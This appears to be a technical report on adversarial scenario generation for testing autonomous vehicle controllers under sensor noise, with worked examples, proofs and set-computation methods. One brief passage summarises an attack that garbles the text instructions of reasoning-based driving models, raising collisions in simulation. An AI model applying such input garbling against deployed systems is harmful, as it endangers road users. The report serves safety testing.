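# Synthesis-guided adversarial testing of gray-box autonomous systems with imperfect sensors

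## The test problem: a known plant, an unknown controller and imperfect sensors

An autonomous system such as a self-driving car works in a cycle. Its sensors measure the surroundings, a controller turns the measurements into an action such as steering or braking, and the action changes what the sensors measure next. Engineers can investigate whether this cycle can end in an accident through verification, which proves that no combination of circumstances leads to one, or falsification, which searches for a combination that does. Verification is hard when the controller contains a neural network or solves an optimisation problem at every step, so much practical work uses falsification, mostly with tools that repeatedly simulate the complete system and look for failures.

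Those tools don't use a model of how the system moves, which engineers often have. A car's motion, for example, follows fairly simple equations even when nobody can write down what its controller computes. Yang and Ozay (2021), in *Synthesis-guided Adversarial Scenario Generation for Gray-box Feedback Control Systems with Sensing Imperfections*, use such equations to compute which combinations of outside influence and sensor error would be dangerous, and they query the controller only at a few chosen observations. Their method extends *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases* (Chou, Sahin and colleagues, 2018), which assumed that the controller receives the exact state of the vehicle.

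### The closed loop

Picture a vehicle from above, heading down the page towards an obstacle that it must pass on the left or on the right. Its state x is the set of numbers that describe it at one moment, here the horizontal position x₁ and the height x₂ on the page. The plant, which is the physical process under control, follows a rule for the next state:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t), w(t))

The letter u stands for the control action and w for the disturbance, an outside influence on the plant itself, such as a gust of wind or another car's braking. The controller never receives x. It receives an observation,

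y(t) = g(x(t), v(t)),

in which v is the sensor noise, the error that separates the observation from the true state. A static controller π computes its action from the latest observation alone, u(t) = π(y(t)), and keeps no memory of earlier ones. Plant, sensors and controller running together make up the closed loop.

The first example in Yang and Ozay supplies numbers, without units. Steering adds u to the horizontal position, with u anywhere between −1.2 and 1.2, and the vehicle drops by 1 at every step because it has no brake:

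x₁(t+1) = x₁(t) + u(t) + w₁(t)
x₂(t+1) = x₂(t) − 1 + w₂(t)

The disturbance must satisfy |w₁| + |w₂| ≤ 0.2, so a sideways push of 0.2 rules out any vertical push. The sensor reports the true position plus an error of at most 1 horizontally and 0.1 vertically. The unsafe set is the obstacle, the rectangle [3, 17] × [0, 3], and the safe set is everything outside it. Runs may begin anywhere in the initial set, the strip [0, 20] × [17, 20] near the top of the page.

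An adversarial scenario is a triple (x₀, w, v) consisting of a starting state in the initial set, a sequence of disturbances and a sequence of sensor noise, all within their bounds, which together bring the state into the unsafe set after finitely many steps. The triple determines the whole run, since f, g and π fix every subsequent observation, action and state. A scenario shows that a violation is possible within the stated bounds but does not give its probability, and its value depends on how realistic those bounds are.

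### What the tester knows

White-box testing requires the equations or code of every part of the system. In black-box testing, the tester can only run the system and observe its output. Gray-box testing lies between the two. *Analyzing Cyber-Physical Systems from the Perspective of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines it loosely, as testing with some knowledge of the underlying model but without the aim of full analytical coverage, and different authors have made the term specific in different ways.

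Yang and Ozay treat the plant as known and the controller as unknown. The tester knows f, g and the bounds on w and v, but has no formula for π. The tester can, however, give the controller any observation y and read off the action. This is fairly generous access. It requires a test bench on which the controller accepts made-up observations, and a finished car on a track may not allow that.

Yaghoubi and Fainekos (2018), in *Gray-box Adversarial Testing for Control Systems with Machine Learning Component*, use "gray-box" for a different arrangement. They merge the plant and its neural network into a single function, dx/dt = f(x, w), and assume that a modelling tool can supply linear approximations of the merged system at points along a trajectory. The search uses these approximations to repeatedly adjust the starting state and the input so that the trajectory comes closer to violating the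 requirement. Because this method finds only local optima, random sampling or simulated annealing supplies new starting points. The search can find violations efficiently, but the merged function has no separate control input u, so a tester cannot use it to work out whether a different controller would have avoided the violation.

*Compositional Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Machine Learning Components* (Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia, 2017) uses "gray-box" in a third sense. Its gray box is a simulator plus some knowledge of the machine-learning components inside it, but no extra knowledge of the plant. The rest of this report uses "gray-box" in Yang and Ozay's sense.

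### Why a fooled component is not yet a failed system

A wrong output from one component need not lead to a violation, so it is not enough to fool the car's image classifier with the small, carefully chosen input changes long known to fool neural networks. Yang and Ozay note that with an obstacle ahead, turning left is sometimes as good as turning right, so an attack that flips the choice may do no harm. *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning* (Dreossi, Jha and Seshia, 2018) shows the same thing for an emergency braking system, using two images in which the classifier missed a car. One car was too far away to be a hazard, but the other was close by and slightly on the wrong side of the road, so missing it could lead to a violation of the safe distance.

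Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, tested whether attacks that fool an object detector also make a car run a stop sign. They attached published attack patterns to full-size stop signs, filmed them with a phone from 45 metres down to 4, and ran object detectors on the footage. They then fed the detection rates into a simulated car with its own tracking, planning and control. The most effective attack fooled the detector 71.2% of the time, but no attack made the car cross the stop line in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour.

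The cause was braking distance. At 30 miles per hour the car needed about 15 metres to stop. Between 15 and 20 metres, the detector still saw the sign 90.4% of the time under one typical attack, so the tracker had picked it up before the car had to brake. The headline rate also overstates the attack's effect. It averages misses over nine distance bands, and the same average for the unaltered sign is about 66%, because the detector saw practically nothing beyond 20 metres in either case (the 66% is calculated from the detection rates that Wang and colleagues publish). Wang and colleagues used knowledge of the plant to identify where an error would matter. Redesigning the attacks around the vehicle's physical limits and the rest of the driving software raised the violation rate in simulation by around 70%.

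The gap remains in newer driving models. *ReasonBreak* (Teymoorianfard, Petit and colleagues, 2026) garbled the text instructions to two NVIDIA models that write out their reasoning before they plan a path. In closed-loop simulation, the garbling changed the meaning of the reasoning in up to 62% of cases and degraded the path in up to 72%, and collisions rose. The two effects were only weakly correlated. The reasoning often changed without affecting the driving, and large deviations sometimes occurred when the reasoning had hardly changed.

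A good component score can also mislead. *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors* (2023) describes perception errors that look benign by the usual metrics but still cause driving failures. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports tests on commercial sign-recognition systems in which attacks could succeed every time against certain functions, but succeeded far less often than expected overall. One likely reason is that many of these systems remember where they saw a sign. A controller with such a memory is not static, so it falls outside the problem that Yang and Ozay address.

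To find the situations in which an error matters, Dreossi and colleagues, in the 2017 framework, analyse the system twice, once with a hypothetical classifier that is always right and once with one that is always wrong. Misclassification can make the difference in situations that are safe with the first classifier and unsafe with the second, so the search concentrates on those. Situations that are unsafe even with perfect perception have some other fault. Yang and Ozay need a similar division, but they want to know which situations no controller could handle safely, not only which ones defeat the controller under test.

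### Safety as a game

Chou and colleagues point out that the requirement "do not crash" is easy to falsify, because a slow car can cut in so close ahead of a fast one that they collide whatever is steering. An engineer learns nothing about the software from such a collision. To exclude such cases, they treat safety as a game with two sides. At each step the controller's side picks u, with exact knowledge of the state, and the environment's side picks w. The controller's side wins if the state stays safe forever. The tester plays for the environment, in what control theorists call the dual game, and wins by driving the plant into the unsafe set.

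The states from which the controller's side can always win form the largest controlled invariant set, R. The states from which the environment's side can force a violation form the dual winning set, D. Yang and Ozay compute D backwards from the accident:

D₀ = the unsafe set
Dₖ₊₁ = Dₖ together with every state x such that, for every u, there is a w with f(x, u, w) in Dₖ

D is the union of all these sets. Under mild technical conditions, R is exactly the set of states outside D. "For every u there is a w" means that the disturbance may respond to the action. Chou and colleagues used a stricter condition in their own computation, where one w, fixed in advance, has to work against every u. This can give a smaller set.

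The recursion does not depend on π, the controller under test, so a tester can compute D once and use it against any controller for the same plant, however complicated. Both titles use the word "synthesis" because the same calculation can also be used to build a controller. Anyone who knows R can build a safe controller for exact sensing by always choosing a u that keeps the state inside R.

### Computing D by hand

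This example is simple enough to work by hand, and the figures below are calculated from its numbers rather than taken from Yang and Ozay. For any target rectangle [a, b] × [c, d], we want the states from which the environment can force the vehicle into the target one step later. Full steering is the hardest action to counter. If the vehicle steers left by 1.2, a disturbance of 0.2 to the right leaves a net move of 1 to the left, so the vehicle lands in the target only if x₁ was at least a + 1. Similarly, full steering to the right requires x₁ ≤ b − 1. Countering gentler steering takes no larger disturbance. The vehicle also falls by 1, so x₂ must lie between c + 1 and d + 1.

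Each backward step thus trims 1 from both sides of the rectangle and lifts it by 1. Starting from the obstacle, k steps give

[3 + k, 17 − k] × [k, 3 + k].

After three steps this is [6, 14] × [3, 6]. After seven it has shrunk to a vertical line at x₁ = 10, between heights 7 and 10. An eighth step would need x₁ to be at least 11 and at most 9, so the sequence stops. Stacked together, the rectangles form a stepped pyramid on top of the obstacle. (With the stricter rule of Chou and colleagues the line at the tip disappears: full steering either way spans a width of 2.4, and the rectangle below is only 2 wide.)

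D is slightly larger than the pyramid. For example, the point (4.5, 4.2) lies in none of the rectangles, yet a downward push of 0.2 puts the vehicle inside the obstacle on the next step whichever way it steers. All of D lies on or below both of the lines x₂ = x₁ and x₂ = 20 − x₁, which meet at height 10. If x₂ is greater than x₁ and the vehicle steers fully left, the difference x₂ − x₁ changes by 0.2 + w₂ − w₁ at each step. The bound on the disturbance keeps this change from being negative, so x₂ stays greater than x₁, and the vehicle misses the obstacle because every point of the obstacle has x₂ ≤ x₁. By symmetry, steering fully right avoids the obstacle when x₂ is greater than 20 − x₁. Runs begin at height 17 or above, so a controller given the vehicle's exact position could get past the obstacle from every permitted start.

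### Hopeless starts and controller-specific scenarios

No controller could have prevented a crash that begins inside D, say at (10, 8), and Yang and Ozay call such a scenario generic. They look instead for controller-specific scenarios, which begin outside D, where some other controller might have stayed safe.

One of the test controllers steers fully left when the observed horizontal position is 10 or less and fully right when it is more. Suppose the vehicle starts at (10.3, 17) with no disturbance. A sensor error of −0.5 makes the observation 9.8, so the vehicle moves left to 9.1. An error of +1 then makes the observation 10.1, so the vehicle moves back to 10.3. If these two errors keep alternating, the vehicle moves left and right as it falls. After eight steps it is at (10.3, 9), inside D, where even perfect sensing could no longer guarantee an escape. After fourteen steps it is at (10.3,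 3), on the edge of the obstacle. A controller that ignored its sensors and always steered left would have passed safely from the same start.

That stubborn controller can fail even with no disturbance and no sensor error. From (20, 17), it reaches (3.2, 3) after fourteen steps and hits the obstacle. So when a run that starts outside D ends in a violation, sensor noise may have caused it, but a poor control rule could also have done so by itself.

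Starting outside D also does not guarantee that a better controller exists for the same sensors. Yang and Ozay show this with a six-state toy system in which states 3 and 4 require opposite actions and the sensor can confuse them. Both states are in R, but every controller that works from observations fails from at least one of them, and the remedy would be a better sensor. In the swerving example, the noise sequence was easy to write down because the steering rule was known. A tester who can only query the controller has to find that sequence another way.

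## How the algorithm finds a violation, and what is proved about it

A tester who knew the steering rule could find that sequence by running the closed loop backwards. The calculation starts from D. The next set contains every state that some permitted sensor error and disturbance would carry into D under the rule, and the calculation repeats until it reaches the initial set:

B₀ = D
Bₖ₊₁ = every state x such that, for some observation y that x can produce and some w, f(x, π(y), w) is in Bₖ

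These are the true backward reachable sets of the closed loop. Computing them requires a simple formula for π, so the calculation is impractical for a large neural network and impossible for a controller that can only be queried. Yang and Ozay instead compute smaller sets inside the true ones. These can suffice because a tester needs to find only one violation.

### One query per backward step

Call a state x compatible with an observation y if some permitted sensor noise turns x into y. The search then goes as follows:

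1. Choose a starting set X₀ inside D.
2. Find Yₖ₊₁, the set of every observation y such that, for every action u, there are a compatible state x and a disturbance w with f(x, u, w) in Xₖ.
3. Choose one observation y from Yₖ₊₁ and query the controller there.
4. Let Xₖ₊₁ be the set of every state x compatible with y such that, for some w, f(x, π(y), w) is in Xₖ.
5. Repeat from step 2 with the new set, and stop when it overlaps the initial set.

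The algorithm finds the dangerous observations without any knowledge of the controller, and needs only a single controller output to work out which states to keep. The set calculations (linear programs, for a plant like the swerving vehicle) therefore take the same amount of computation whether the controller is a lookup table or a neural network. Only the time the controller takes to process a query differs.

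The method works because of the order of the quantifiers in step 2. "For every action there is a compatible state" allows the state to depend on the action. In the six-state toy system, the two confusable states are 3 and 4, D consists of states 5 and 6, and the two actions are blue and red. Suppose the controller observes "3", so the true state could be 3 or 4. Blue leads into D from state 4, and red leads into D from state 3. The observation "3" therefore qualifies, although neither state belongs to D.

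If the order were reversed, the condition would require a single compatible state from which every action leads into D. Such a state is already in D by definition, so the search would never leave D. Yang and Ozay's condition describes a controller that is bound to fail because it cannot tell two states apart, while the reversed condition describes one that is bound to fail even with perfect sensing.

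Any observation in Yₖ₊₁ works in step 3, but the choice affects how far back the search gets. An observation close to the initial set moves the search furthest in one step, but it often leaves Xₖ₊₁ so thin that no observation qualifies at the next step. One near the centre of Yₖ₊₁ moves it less but leaves a thicker set. Yang and Ozay use a weighted average, with weight 0.6 on the closest observation and 0.4 on the centre.

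### The swerving vehicle by hand

This example uses the swerving vehicle again, with the same sensor noise (up to 1 horizontally and 0.1 vertically) and the controller that switches direction at an observed position of 10. The search has no access to the switching rule. The numbers below were calculated for this report from the example's equations, since Yang and Ozay publish only plots of their sets.

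The top step of the pyramid above the obstacle has zero width, so the calculation starts from the rectangle just below it, X₀ = [9, 11] × [6, 9]. As in the calculation of D, full left steering can bring the vehicle into X₀ only if x₁ was at least 10, and full right steering only if x₁ was at most 10. When the observed position is 10, the true position can be anywhere from 9 to 11. This range covers both cases and all gentler steering, so the observation (10, 9.9) qualifies.

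The controller answers −1.2. Among the compatible states, those with x₁ between 10 and 11 can land in X₀. Their heights run from 9.8 to 10 and drop to between 8.8 and 9, which is also inside X₀. This gives X₁ = [10, 11] × [9.8, 10]. The following steps repeat the calculation, each time with an observation at the horizontal middle of the current set:

| Step | Observation queried | Answer | States kept |
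|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 9.9) | −1.2 | [10, 11] × [9.8, 10] |
| 2 | (10.5, 10.9) | +1.2 | [9.5, 10] × [10.8, 11] |
| 3 | (9.75, 11.9) | −1.2 | [10.5, 10.75] × [11.8, 12] |
| 4 | (10.625, 12.9) | +1.2 | [9.625, 9.75] × [12.8, 13] |
| ... | ... | ... | ... |
| 8 | (10.664, 16.9) | +1.2 | [9.664, 9.672] × [16.8, 17] |
| 9 | (9.668, 17.9) | −1.2 | [10.664, 10.668] × [17.8, 18] |

Each set is half as wide as the previous one and sits 1 higher. The sets alternate between the two sides of the line x₁ = 10. The eighth set touches the initial set [0, 20] × [17, 20] at height 17, and the ninth lies entirely inside it.

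The tester now builds a scenario by running forward through these sets. The vehicle starts at (10.667, 17.9), which is in X₉. A sensor error of −0.999 makes the observed position 9.668, the controller steers left, and a disturbance of +0.2 leaves the vehicle at 9.667, inside X₈. An error of +0.997 then makes the observed position 10.664, the controller steers right, and a disturbance of −0.2 puts the vehicle back at 10.667. This pattern continues as the vehicle falls. The errors needed decrease in magnitude as the sets widen, reaching −0.667 at the ninth step.

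After nine steps the vehicle is at (9.667, 8.9), inside D, and the sensor noise no longer matters. From here the tester plays the dual game. At each step it queries the controller at whatever the controller observes, then picks the disturbance that counters the controller's output. The vehicle enters the obstacle six steps later, at height 2.9. The run takes fifteen steps, the same length as the violation Yang and Ozay report for this controller, and uses one query per step.

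### Why a scenario that the search finds is real

Yang and Ozay prove by a short induction that every set Xₖ lies inside the true backward reachable set Bₖ (Theorem 1).

The claim holds for k = 0 because B₀ = D and the tester chose X₀ inside D. Now suppose it holds for some k, and take any state x in Xₖ₊₁. By construction, x can produce the observation y that the tester queried, and some disturbance carries x into Xₖ under the controller's actual answer. Since Xₖ lies inside Bₖ, that disturbance also carries x into Bₖ, so x belongs to Bₖ₊₁ by definition. Therefore Xₖ₊₁ lies inside Bₖ₊₁, and by induction the claim holds for every k.

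The argument does not depend on the condition used to select y. If a tester queried at random observations, every state kept would still lead to a real violation, but many queries would leave no states. The condition in step 2 guarantees that at least one state remains, because if every action is dangerous from some compatible state, then the action the controller gives is too.

A scenario found by the search is therefore a genuine violation in the model, because it starts from a permitted state, every error and disturbance is within its bounds, and every action is the controller's own output. The theorem assumes that the controller gives the same output in the run as it gave on the test bench. A controller with a random element or a time limit on its calculations may not do this. The theorem also covers only the model. If the real sensor never errs by more than 0.3 horizontally, the run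 above cannot happen on the real vehicle.

### Why an unsuccessful search proves nothing

The sets found can be far smaller than the true ones. In the example, X₉ is about 0.004 wide, but the same controller fails from every permitted start with x₁ above 9 and up to 11, a band 2 wide. From any x₁ above 10 and up to 11, an error of at most 1 makes the vehicle appear to be at 10, so the controller steers left, and the disturbance limits the move to exactly 1. From there, an error of at most 1 makes the vehicle appear to be just to the right of 10, and it moves back.

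The search loses most of this band because it has no information about where the controller changes direction. It queries in the middle of each set and keeps only half the width. A tester who knew the rule would query alternately at 10 and just above 10 and keep a width of almost 1 at every step.

The sets can be small as long as they reach the initial set, but with less noise they stop short of it. The same calculation can be repeated with horizontal noise of up to 0.9. An observation qualifies only if it is compatible with two states: one from which full left steering lands in the current set, and one from which full right steering does. If the set has half-width h, those two states are at least 2 − 2h apart. The states compatible with one observation span twice the maximum noise, so the maximum noise must be at least 1 − h.

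With noise of 0.9, h must therefore be at least 0.1. Starting from the same rectangle, the half-widths are 1, 0.45, 0.175 and 0.0375, and no fourth observation qualifies. The search stops at height 12, five short of the initial set. Querying at the best edge of the permitted range instead of the middle adds two more sets and reaches height 14, still short of the initial set.

The controller still fails. When it starts at (10.5, 17), a sensor error of −0.5 makes it steer left, and a disturbance of +0.2 leaves it at 9.5. A sensor error of +0.6 then makes it steer right, and a disturbance of −0.2 brings it back to 10.5. These two steps repeat, and after eight steps in total it is at (10.5, 9), inside D. Any horizontal noise above 0.5 is enough to cause this failure.

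With noise of 0.5 or below, the controller is safe from every permitted start. An error can then cause a wrong move only within 0.5 of the line x₁ = 10, and that move carries the vehicle at least 1 sideways, so no error can cause a second one. The controller then steers steadily to one side, and the vehicle passes the obstacle. With noise of 0.4, the search stops after a single set. An unsuccessful search at 0.9, where the controller can crash, therefore looks much the same as one at 0.4, where it can't.

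The search fails at 0.9 because step 2 requires every action the steering allows to be dangerous, while a real violation requires only the action the controller takes to be dangerous. Yang and Ozay reduce this problem by splitting the range of actions into smaller pieces and applying the condition to one piece at a time. They do not claim that the resulting method is complete, meaning that it always finds a violation when one exists. A complete method would amount to verification, and most verification problems with continuous states are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case. A simpler obstacle is that an unknown controller may do anything at an observation that nobody has queried.

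### What noise of 1 means

The 1 in the condition above is the steering authority minus the disturbance, 1.2 − 0.2. Once the noise offsets this difference, the search can always continue, because an observation at the middle of the current set qualifies however narrow the set is, and every possible answer leaves a new set at least half as wide. Nine steps can shift the sets sideways by at most 9 in total, so the last set lies between 1 and 19.

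So with horizontal noise of 1, the search succeeds against every static controller for this plant, and by Theorem 1 every one of them has a real violation from a permitted start. For instance, the controller that always steers left gives −1.2 at every query, and its sets drift to the right until the ninth lies at about x₁ = 18. The argument for all static controllers is again a calculation from the example's numbers. It agrees with Yang and Ozay's finding that their search broke all four controllers they tried on this plant.

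The starts differ from one controller to the next. For each start, some static controller gets past the obstacle, but no single static controller does so from every start. Below 1, the guarantee no longer holds, and the outcome depends on the controller and on how well the search chooses its observations.

### Why the controller must be static

In the six-state system, state 1 always leads to state 3, where blue is safe, and state 2 always leads to state 4, where red is safe. One controller that Yang and Ozay define stores its first observation, then always chooses red if that observation was "2" and blue otherwise. It is safe when the system starts in either state 1 or state 2, because the first observation determines which of the two confusable states, 3 or 4, the system must be in later.

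When the search queries this controller at "3" with no earlier observations, the controller answers blue. Blue is fatal in state 4, so X₁ contains state 4. State 2 leads to state 4 whatever the controller does, so X₂ contains state 2, and the search reports a violation from state 2. This violation does not exist, because in a real run from state 2 the controller would have seen "2" first and would choose red. The induction behind Theorem 1 fails because the controller can answer an isolated query differently than it would during a run, so π(y) no longer stands for a single action.

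Every static controller fails in state 3 or state 4, so none is safe from both starts. Raskin (2006), in *Controller Synthesis and Implementability Issues*, gives a similar small game in which one observation covers several states and no single action works in all of them, and concludes that the controller needs memory.

The swerving vehicle is a clearer example. Suppose its controller has one bit of memory and steers left for ever if the first observed position is at most 10, and right for ever otherwise. With noise of 1, a vehicle that goes left started at x₁ = 11 or less and at height 17 or more. It is therefore above the line x₂ = x₁, from where steady left steering always clears the obstacle. The same holds on the right by symmetry. This controller is therefore safe against all permitted noise and disturbance, on a plant where every static controller fails. But if the test bench resets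 it before every query, its outputs are the same as those of the static controller in the table, and the search would report the same fifteen-step crash.

A state estimator, which combines successive observations with a model of the motion, stores much more than one bit. In the run from the table, the first observation of 9.668 means the true position is between 8.668 and 10.668. After full left steering and at most 0.2 of disturbance, the vehicle must be between 7.268 and 9.668. The second observation, 10.664, rules out everything below 9.664. The vehicle must therefore be between 9.664 and 9.668, clearly left of 10. Errors this large, switching sign at every step, work well against a static controller but let an estimator locate the vehicle almost exactly. To mislead an estimator, a tester would need errors that make the observations fit a plausible path.

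A controller with memory can track the set of states that fit everything it has observed and done so far. Raskin describes a 1984 construction by Reif that turns the original game into a new one whose states are these sets. *Algorithms for Omega-Regular Games with Imperfect Information* (2007) shows that a controller that sees only observations can be sure of winning the original game exactly when a controller that knows the current set can be sure of winning the new one.

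The drawback is that the number of subsets grows exponentially with the number of states. Six states have 63 non-empty subsets and a hundred states have more than 10³⁰, although both Raskin and the 2007 paper give algorithms that avoid listing them all. *A Framework for Output-Feedback Symbolic Control* (2020) uses these games to build controllers from a finite model of the plant, which is a different task from testing an unknown controller. To test a controller with memory, a tester would have to query it with whole histories of observations, and the number of possible histories grows with every step.

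A tester could in principle make such a controller static again by treating its memory as part of the plant's state and each memory update as part of its action. The tester would then have to be able to read and overwrite the memory. Step 2 would also be much harder to satisfy, because every combination of steering and memory update would have to be dangerous. Yang and Ozay do not attempt this. They defend the restriction on the grounds that static controllers are common, citing neural networks and model predictive control, which makes a new plan a few steps ahead at each moment. That is fair for the controller alone, but not for a complete driving system with a tracker, like the one in the stop-sign experiments.

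### Disturbances that no controller can withstand

Memory cannot help if the disturbance alone is too strong. Trodden, Maestre and Ishii (2025), in *On the Limits of Robust Control Under Adversarial Disturbances*, give formulas for a size of disturbance beyond which no control law can keep a system within its limits, even if it knows the exact state at every step. They consider linear systems,

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t) + w(t),

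in which the state must stay in a fixed set for ever. The simplest formulas concern a direction in which the system, left alone, multiplies its displacement by a positive factor λ at each step. Suppose that the limits are the same on both sides. Let a be the distance from the centre to the edge of the permitted set in that direction and b the furthest that the control can push in one step. If λa is greater than b, no control law works once the disturbance exceeds

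b/λ, when λ is at least 1
(1 − λ)a + b, when λ is less than 1.

The sideways motion of the swerving vehicle has λ = 1 and b = 1.2. If the vehicle had to stay in a lane (with edges more than 1.2 from the centre), no controller could keep it there against a disturbance above 1.2, which is six times the 0.2 in the example. The reason is simple: such a disturbance outweighs full steering by a fixed amount at every step, so the vehicle eventually leaves however wide the lane is. If displacements grew by a fifth at each step, the limit would fall to 1. If they halved at each step, the width of the lane would matter, and with edges 5 from the centre the limit would rise to 3.7. (These three figures are calculated from the formulas.)

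Trodden and colleagues also derive an attack from this. The attacker observes which side of the centre the state is on and pushes it further that way with full force. When the disturbance exceeds the bound, the attack drives the state out of the permitted set in finite time, whatever the controller does.

The formulas give only sufficient conditions, so a disturbance smaller than they specify may already be too large. In one of the paper's examples, an exhaustive search found a critical size slightly below the formula's value. The theorems also require the permitted set to be convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. A lane is convex, but the free space around an obstacle is not, so they do not apply directly to the swerving problem.

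In the recursion for D, each backward step trims the rectangle above the obstacle by 1.2 minus the disturbance on each side. At a disturbance of 1.2 it trims nothing, and the pyramid becomes a column of constant width that rises without limit. Already at 0.7, each step trims only 0.5, and the tip of the pyramid reaches height 17, the lower edge of the initial set. A crash is then unavoidable from the permitted start (10, 17), even for a controller that knows its exact position. A tester who widens the disturbance bounds to provoke more failures therefore has to recompute D first, or some of the new failures will be ones that no controller could have prevented.

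## Computing the sets: polytopes, zonotopes and model error

The sets in the swerving example are rectangles, so anyone can work them out by hand. In most plants the variables affect one another, which tilts and stretches the sets, and a computer needs a general way to store them and calculate with them. Yang and Ozay supply one for switched affine plants, which follow the rule

x(t+1) = Aₛx(t) + Bₛu(t) + Kₛ + Eₛw(t).

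The letter s stands for a mode, such as a gear, that the controller selects together with u. Within a mode, the matrices A, B and E and the constant K stay the same. The swerving vehicle has one mode, and its K supplies the drop of 1 at each step. The sensor follows a similar rule, y(t) = Cx(t) + Fv(t), to which the general form adds a term in u. (The worked figures for the swerving vehicle below are again calculated from the example's numbers.)

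### Finding a dangerous observation

A polytope is a bounded convex set with flat sides. A computer can store it as a list of inequalities or a list of corners. The obstacle [3, 17] × [0, 3], for instance, takes four inequalities or four corners.

Step 2 of the search needs an observation at which every action is dangerous from some compatible state. If all the sets involved are polytopes, it is enough to check the corners of the control set, even though there are infinitely many actions. For the swerving vehicle, the corners are full left and full right. With X₀ = [9, 11] × [6, 9], the observation (10, 9.9) and no disturbance, full left takes the compatible state (10.5, 9.9) to (9.3, 8.9), and full right takes (9.5, 9.9) to (10.7, 8.9). Both end inside X₀. An action of 0.6 lies three quarters of the way from full left to full right. The state three quarters of the way from (10.5, 9.9) to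 (9.5, 9.9) is (9.75, 9.9), and the action takes it to (10.35, 8.9), which is also inside X₀. The same argument covers every action, because the plant's dynamics preserve blends, and the set of compatible states and X₀ are both convex, so each contains every blend of its points.

The condition therefore becomes a linear program, a search for numbers that satisfy linear equations and inequalities, which standard software solves quickly. The unknowns are an observation y and, for every combination of a mode and a corner of the control set, a separate copy of the state, the disturbance and the noise. In each copy, the noise and disturbance must stay within their bounds, the state and noise must produce y, and the action must take the state into the current set Xₖ. All the copies share the same y because the controller cannot distinguish between them.

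| Plant | Modes | Corners | Copies | Numbers per copy | Unknowns, with y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swerving vehicle | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 14 |
| Voltage converter with two switching patterns | 2 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 14 |
| Two cars at a crossing | 1 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 72 |

These counts follow from the dimensions Yang and Ozay give for three of their examples. The converter has no control apart from its mode, so it needs one copy per mode. The last row assumes that each car's driving force has its own upper and lower limit. Each additional independent control input doubles the number of corners, so a plant with ten such inputs would need 1,024 copies per mode.

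### Why projection limits polytopes to four dimensions

After the query, the tester knows the controller's action. The next set contains every state that is compatible with y and from which that action can lead into Xₖ. The combinations of state, disturbance and noise that meet these conditions form a polytope, which has six dimensions for the swerving vehicle and sixteen for the two cars. The tester computes the set by projecting this polytope onto the state coordinates.

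One way to compute the projection is Fourier–Motzkin elimination, which removes one variable at a time by requiring each of its lower bounds to be no greater than each of its upper bounds. For the horizontal position in the first backward step, the controller answers −1.2, and the conditions are

9 ≤ x₁ − 1.2 + w₁ ≤ 11 and −0.2 ≤ w₁ ≤ 0.2.

The lower bounds on w₁ are 10.2 − x₁ and −0.2, and the upper bounds are 12.2 − x₁ and 0.2. Two of the four pairs of lower and upper bounds are always satisfied, and the other two give x₁ ≥ 10 and x₁ ≤ 12.4. Combining these with the observation, which confines x₁ to [9, 11], gives [10, 11], as in the earlier table.

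The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of inequalities. Ten lower and ten upper bounds give a hundred pairs, and if the resulting inequalities split evenly into lower and upper bounds on the next variable, they give 2,500. Many are redundant, but the software has to identify them. *Reachable-Set Decomposition for Real-Time Aggregation of Multi-Zone HVAC Fleets* (2026) describes the same growth in models of heating and cooling, where each connected zone of a building adds variables. Its remedy is to store each set as a stretched and shifted box that lies inside the exact set. Yang and Ozay run their polytope version in MPT3, a published toolbox for such calculations, and the projection restricts it to plants with at most four state variables.

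### The zonotope version

For larger plants, Yang and Ozay use zonotopes. A zonotope has a centre c and a list of vectors called generators, and it contains every point

c + θ₁g₁ + θ₂g₂ + … + θₙgₙ, with each θ between −1 and 1.

The obstacle is a zonotope with centre (10, 1.5) and generators (7, 0) and (0, 1.5). The disturbance set |w₁| + |w₂| ≤ 0.2 is also a zonotope, with centre (0, 0) and generators (0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, −0.1). Every zonotope is symmetric about its centre, so a triangle is not a zonotope.

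Zonotopes can be added together or multiplied by a matrix without projection. Adding two zonotopes, which means forming every sum of a point from one and a point from the other, only requires adding their centres and joining their lists of generators. Applying a matrix only requires multiplying the centre and each generator by it.

The method assumes that the control, disturbance and noise sets are zonotopes and that the sensor reports every state variable, each with its own error (C is the identity matrix). The matrix A must also be invertible so that the method can run a step backwards. A is always invertible when the model comes from sampling a continuous-time linear plant. The example of two cars at a crossing doesn't meet the sensor assumption, because each car forms its own estimate of all four state variables and the observation therefore contains eight numbers.

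Under these assumptions, the next set is the overlap of two zonotopes. One contains the states from which the controller's action can lead into Xₖ, and the other contains the states compatible with y. The overlap need not be a zonotope, as Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot (2010) point out in *A Logical Product Approach to Zonotope Intersection*. For example, if one set is a rectangle and a slanted edge of the other cuts across its corner, the overlap can be a triangle.

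Yang and Ozay therefore look for a zonotope inside the overlap. They pool the generators of both sets and multiply each one by its own factor λ, which cannot be negative. A linear program then chooses the centre and the factors so that the result fits inside both sets and the sum of the factors is as large as possible. (The paper prints the matrix of factors to the left of the generators. It belongs on the right, where each factor scales one generator, as in the similar method of *Set operations and order reductions for constrained zonotopes* (2020).)

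By Theorem 1, the smaller set cannot introduce a false violation, but it can miss real ones. A zonotope is centrally symmetric, so it can fill at most two thirds of a triangle, and the losses accumulate over many steps. Nothing is lost in the first step of the swerving example, because the overlap is the rectangle [10, 11] × [9.8, 10] and the linear program recovers all of it. The zonotope version is slower than the polytope version in two or three dimensions, but it works for plants with ten state variables.

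### Faster set calculations since 2021

The dual winning set D requires a harder operation, because every action must be dangerous from the same state. To take a set one step back, the tester enlarges it by the disturbance, then keeps only the points that stay inside the enlarged set whatever the controller does. This second step is called the Minkowski difference. For the obstacle, the horizontal half-width goes from 7 to 7 + 0.2 − 1.2 = 6, matching the trim of 1 per side found earlier. The Minkowski difference of two zonotopes is not always a zonotope.

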